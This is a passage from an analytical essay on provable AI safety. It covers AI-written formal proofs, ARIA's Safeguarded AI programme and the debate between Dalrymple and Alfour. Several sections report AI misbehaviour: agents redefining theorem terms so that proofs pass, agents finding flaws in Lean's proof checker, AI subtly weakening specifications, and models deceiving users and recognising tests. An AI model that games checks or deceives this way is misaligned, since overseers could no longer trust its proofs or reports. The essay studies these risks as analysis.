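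Shah and Leike could fit this explanation too, if they left proof-based research because they already doubted the value of proof for AI. But experience in their new field might have changed their judgment, or machine learning might have offered more interesting jobs. Their careers alone don't show whether their judgment changed before or after they moved.

**Employers and funders might select people by their views.** The 2024 paper gives this explanation some support. Twelve of its seventeen authors worked at universities, three at small research organisations and one at ARIA. Only Szegedy, then at xAI, worked for a company that develops large AI models. Hatfield-Dodds was at Anthropic when the public argument began, and Leike and Shah built their careers in empirical alignment at such companies. In this small group, employer distinguishes the paper's authors from the other three better than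 training does.

Employers may select researchers partly for their views on provable safety. A company with a model to release next month needs safety methods that work on that model, so it will tend to hire people who think such methods are worthwhile. A professor can spend ten years on an idea that no current product could use. ARIA pays for research on GSAI and attracts people who believe in it. But this group was hand-picked, like the list of exceptions, and people may also choose employers who share their views, so we can't conclude from it that employers do the selecting.

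Selection can begin before researchers have permanent jobs. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test in which applicants to the fellowship evaluate a hypothetical research direction. About 394 of the roughly 600 applicants who had reached the third stage for empirical projects took it. If mentors prefer applicants whose taste resembles their own, a field could keep its outlook across generations without training changing anyone's mind. Some of the ten researchers in *TASTE* came from MATS, though they may not have taken this test.

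**Training might change judgment.** The most direct evidence is Gross's remark that he started with proofs because he understood them better, though the remark concerns only his choice of method. Boudreau and colleagues' experiment suggests that training also makes people better at noticing faults in work close to their own. That would make verification experts harsher judges of GSAI, even if their training also made them value proof more.

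A survey would need about 100 people from each field to reliably detect a moderately large effect, such as 60 per cent support in one field and 40 per cent in another. O'Brien and colleagues had eleven ratings of formal verification from all fields combined. People who change their minds offer a different kind of evidence. When someone like Dalrymple revises a judgment years after leaving university, something other than university training must have caused the change.

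## How judgments moved once AI could write proofs

If training fixed people's views of provable safety, new evidence wouldn't change them. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. In 2024, Dickson predicted that AI's help with proofs would come too late to protect people from the most serious threats. By late 2026, AI was writing proofs about widely used software, so people could start to check both predictions.

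### Success rates

In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark described "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification and an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. He reported success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny is a programming language designed for verification, and its automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps that a person must write in Lean. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the source of these rates, attributes Lean's lower rate mostly to AI models having been trained to use it for mathematics rather than programs. The benchmark's set-up probably also contributed, because it showed the model the state of its proof only five times per task, whereas a person using Lean sees it constantly.

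The rates overstate what any one model could do, because they count a task as solved if any of the tested models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5 per cent of tasks in Dafny, according to Wizwand's *Dafny Code Synthesis on Dafny Benchmark Overall Vericoding (aggregate)*. Tegmark also said that the success rate on an easier task, proving an existing program correct, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model's score on that task is about 89 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

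*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tested newer models on Lean tasks from the 2025 study, with the models' reasoning switched off. The best solved 24.6 per cent, and models from the leading American companies gained at most four percentage points over their predecessors. Rates were much higher when researchers let a model work as an agent, which can try a step, read the error message, search the library for a useful lemma and try again. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) gave such agents 100 unproved statements from existing Lean projects. The results depended heavily on the software around the model. The same model proved 93 statements through one coding program and 67 through another.

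Other researchers set harder tasks. *AlgoVeri* (2026) required models to write classical algorithms and prove them correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) required agents to do the same for entire software projects. *AutoSpec* (2026) gave agents translated programs with their specifications, so the agents only had to find the proofs.

| Published | Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
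| September 2025 | *A benchmark for vericoding* | Programs with proofs, in Lean | 27% (all models combined) |
| February 2026 | *AlgoVeri* | Classical algorithms with proofs, in Lean | 12% (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| August 2026 | Ye and colleagues | Whole projects with proofs, in Lean | 27 of 43 projects (best agent) |
| October 2026 | Lwin | Missing proofs in Lean projects | 100 of 100 (best agent) |
| November 2026 | *AutoSpec* | Proofs about translated programs | 73% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

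The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend, but a routine proof now costs very little. One of Lwin's agents proved 93 statements for $69, or about 74 cents each. Agents still struggle when many parts of a project depend on one another. Ye and colleagues report that in such projects, agents tend to work on each specification separately instead of building a library of shared lemmas.

### 123 libraries and a messaging protocol

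The most impressive results involve software people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, they automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. Fuzzing could never cover all of these inputs, which number more than 2 to the power of 500 million. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

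The proofs fill about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). At the seL4 team's pace, people would need nearly 5,000 years of combined work to write that many. AI-written proofs are probably longer than human proofs of the same results, so this figure overstates the labor saved, but the amount is still very large.

The method also makes the choice between testing and proof look less stark. Anthropic's researchers kept the sort of simple property that Hatfield-Dodds prefers to test, but proved it for all inputs up to a limit instead of testing it on a large sample. The proof still covers only the functions that the original test calls, so whoever wrote the test chose what the theorem would be about.

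The second result partly fulfils a promise Tegmark made in his talk, when he said his group was verifying Signal, an encrypted messaging app. That work became Signal Shot, which Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes as a joint effort with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation. In November 2026 a team at Google published *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which presents proofs about the library that implements Signal's protocol. The team proved, for example, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified library, down to individual machine instructions.

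The team had a person guide one AI agent in writing the specifications. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and a gatekeeper accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Nobody needs to read the proofs, but someone should read those 26,000 lines, which are three times the length of the entire seL4 kernel.

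In both projects, AI proved properties of programs that people had written. Neither tests Tegmark's conjecture that people will be able to turn a growing share of what neural networks have learned into verified code as the networks become more intelligent.

### What cheap proofs leave to people

As AI got better at writing proofs, it revealed how often people state the wrong theorem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), AI provers worked through two collections of verified programming tasks and identified faults in 17 of 161 tasks in one (about 11 per cent) and 6 of 189 in the other (about 3 per cent). The most common fault, in nine cases, was incorrect logic in the specification. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand, then let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program was incorrect, which revealed several more mistakes.

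AI can therefore also help with specifications, provided the mistake conflicts with something else, such as the program or a plain-English description. A consistent specification that leaves out what people wanted is much harder to notice. For example, the theorem de Moura presents for the AI-written version of zlib is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gibibyte returns the original. A program that merely copied its input both times would also satisfy the theorem, without compressing anything. Ordinary tests cover this gap, and the new zlib passed them, but nobody has a comparable test suite for a specification like "harms no one".

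An AI trying to get a proof accepted might also change what the theorem means. Lwin's example is the word "greatest". The greatest member of a set must belong to the set and be at least as large as everything else in it. If an agent redefines "greatest" to require only belonging to the set, the theorem looks the same, but 9 now counts as the greatest of 3, 9 and 12. Lwin therefore compares definitions automatically and has a second AI review each proof without seeing how the first one found it.

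The proof checker also needs protection from AI. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's checker. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them. One is Breitner's verified checker and another is a translation of it into Rust, so a bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to affect both. This is a good defence against forged proofs, although it is more elaborate than the 300 lines of Python that Tegmark still mentioned in 2025.

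Tolmach and Klaus (2026) are professional verifiers who write for a company that sells formal verification. In *The proof is in the spec*, they say that AI now lets them attempt projects that were out of reach a few years ago. They also say that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions, a conclusion GSAI's critics would recognise.

AI-written proofs answer the objection that proving takes too much labour, at least for much ordinary software. They don't answer the objections about human biology and psychology, because these proofs model only a processor or a programming language. Dickson's prediction about timing now looks too pessimistic for software, but nothing has yet refuted it for the physical threats he was mainly writing about.

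This may be why no leading critic seems to have announced a change of mind. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds had both said that verified software was worthwhile, so they can welcome the new proofs without conceding anything. They had also asked for working demonstrations, which now exist for libraries and a messaging protocol but not for a drone or a lock. The nearest thing to a shift among empirical researchers is that Carlini co-wrote Anthropic's work with Gross, but Carlini already favoured problems that are easy to define and check, as memory errors in a library are.

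### ARIA changes course

ARIA designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme when AI was much worse at mathematics. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to develop mathematical tools, pay a dedicated team to train AI to use them, and demonstrate the results on physical systems. In November 2025 he cancelled the competition for the AI team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he wrote that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the abilities he needed to arrive soon without ARIA's help, and thought he would probably not have chosen any team. The £18 million reserved for the AI team went to the mathematical tools instead.

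Dalrymple also chose a new example to aim for, a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once had dedicated wires, and AI makes more people able to attack them there. He cited HACMS as evidence that verified software can resist attackers, and argued that feedback comes much faster in computing than in other fields. He also wanted AI companies to train their models with ARIA's tools, because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests.

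Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, confirmed these priorities in a May 2026 thesis. Cybersecurity comes first, and energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools improve. The programme invited proposals from teams to build verified components and from teams to attack them. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first round continued. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate a much safer way to provide powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA says progress has since disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

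Critics can fairly say that the programme has retreated to software, where they always thought proof worked best. But ARIA gave speed and politics as its reasons, and it hadn't tried and failed to model an electricity grid, so the change is weak evidence about whether good world models are possible. Proponents were right that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, and it did so sooner than Dalrymple expected. The part of their plan that fared worst was the expectation that governments would agree in time to require gatekeepers, which neither formal methods nor machine learning teaches anyone to forecast.

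The new plan also depends more on the AI itself, although GSAI's appeal had been that safety wouldn't depend on whether models stayed steerable. Ammann expects people to place their trust in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and wants AI to help write and audit both. The proof checker can catch a bad proof, but it can't detect that an AI subtly weakened a specification while helping to draft it. Ammann therefore lists as an open question whether people should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

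### Dalrymple's change of view

Dalrymple stayed at ARIA as a technical adviser and began to argue for a different route to safety, but he still supports using AI outputs that come with proofs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, he compares an unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they keep it in the right vessel. The AI would work inside a sealed container, and people would take out only programs or small neural networks that came with proofs. He also still thinks people can build useful world models of supply chains, aircraft and power grids, and expects the first tools by the end of 2027.

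He has narrowed some of his claims. To defend against pandemics, he now suggests starting by verifying that an automated factory makes only protective equipment such as masks, rather than verifying that a genetic sequence is harmless. He also estimates that problems with one right answer could account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP, a figure missing from the earlier debate. For many of these problems, people would have to add a long list of tiebreakers, perhaps 50, to leave the AI no choice. That share of GDP is large, but it supports the critics' view that an AI limited to such problems couldn't compete with an unrestricted one.

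Dalrymple largely concedes Dickson's point about timing. In 2022 he predicted that his approach would take five to ten years. By Dalrymple's account, Connor Leahy, a prominent AI safety advocate, predicted 30 to 60 years. Dalrymple considers his forecast on track, but says the method would have to be ready now to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence. He also thinks China's effort to make its own advanced chips has ended any prospect of a general slowdown.

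Yet his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe fell from above 70 per cent in 2022 to below 5 per cent in the interview. (*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (Vals, 2026) records an estimate of 5 to 8 per cent from earlier in the year.) He became more optimistic mainly because of his conversations with AI models. He had long tested new models for signs of wisdom, and in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 began to give answers that impressed him. He now believes that the leading models have acquired a general understanding of what is good and that further training can strengthen it.

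Some of his evidence is public. He cites experiments in which training a model on narrowly harmful examples made it behave badly in general, and infers that training on good examples should likewise make a model behave well in general. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments are better evidence that bad behaviour spreads than that good behaviour does. He finds the conversations more convincing, and calls that evidence "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence". He tells listeners not to adopt his view just because he is convinced, and to try such conversations themselves.

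This evidence would not satisfy researchers from either of the traditions that had argued over GSAI. A verification researcher would ask for a specification of wisdom, and an empirical machine learning researcher would ask how often a model that talks wisely goes on to act badly, which could be measured.

Dalrymple's history also complicates any explanation based on researchers' training. He told Vals that in 2012 he wasn't worried about AI, because he expected intelligent minds to be drawn towards good values. He changed his mind after DeepMind's Go programs showed him that an AI could develop powerful strategy without wisdom. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, affected him most. He then worked on containing AI and spent some time on moral philosophy before committing to formal methods. His pessimism led him to proof rather than resulting from it. When the pessimism faded,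 he kept using formal methods for a new purpose.

That new use is to help well-behaved AIs cooperate. Dalrymple expects some AIs to turn against people whatever anyone does, and wants the others to form a defensive coalition whose members can prove things to one another. He imagines 20 AIs working together, each with a one in 1,000 chance of betraying the group on any day. If they fail independently, the chance that a majority does so on the same day is

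(number of ways to choose 11 of 20) × (1/1,000)¹¹ ≈ 2 in 10²⁸

Larger majorities add almost nothing. If the AIs share a flaw and all fail together, the chance is one in 1,000, and the coalition would turn on people about once every three years. Dalrymple thinks different instructions would probably make the AIs diverse enough, and that using models from several companies would help further. But nobody has shown that AIs trained on much the same text fail independently.

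### Alfour's dissent

Gabriel Alfour, who has fine-tuned many language models and wants to slow AI development, challenged this optimism in a written exchange with Dalrymple (Dalrymple and Alfour, 2026, *Dialogue*). They disagree first about what the models have learned. Alfour thinks that neither people nor AI has discovered a general concept of goodness, and that models often deceive their users, both in conversation and when writing code. Dalrymple agrees that models often deceive users, but he blames training that rewards them for passing tests and says he can perceive a more truthful tendency underneath.

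Alfour mainly objects to the evidence, arguing that people change to fit whatever they spend their time with, however intelligent they are. Dalrymple had said that people with more than 1,000 hours' experience of language models can judge a new one well in about two hours. Alfour thinks the 1,000 hours are a reason to trust that judgment less, because they shape what a person finds wise or persuasive. Dalrymple conceded that he would have stayed away from the models if protecting his own judgment had been his priority, but he thought understanding them mattered more.

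In the comments, Dalrymple advised people to insist on honesty and learn to detect increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour called this advice harmful because someone who objects to each lie they notice until they notice no more can't tell whether the model has become honest or its lies have become too subtle to detect. Dalrymple replied that he still finds subtle deceptions every day and has never claimed that they stop.

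Alfour would rather reason about situations that differ from the present in only one or two ways, because longer speculations mostly reveal the psychology of the person making them. Alfour would accept impressions formed by putting models in many realistic moral situations and recording how they act. Machine learning researchers know how to run that kind of test, though a model might recognise that it is being tested. Another commenter raised the related doubt that a model may know what is good without caring about it.

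Alfour has the stronger case about what other people should believe, and Dalrymple partly agrees, since he tells them not to rely on his conviction. Dalrymple may nevertheless be right about the models. He is confident in their character but still demands proof where mistakes would do the most harm. When Alfour said that people shouldn't use even a society of a million Claudes in critical systems, Dalrymple answered that they should "definitely not" do so without requiring the AIs to use formal verification tools.
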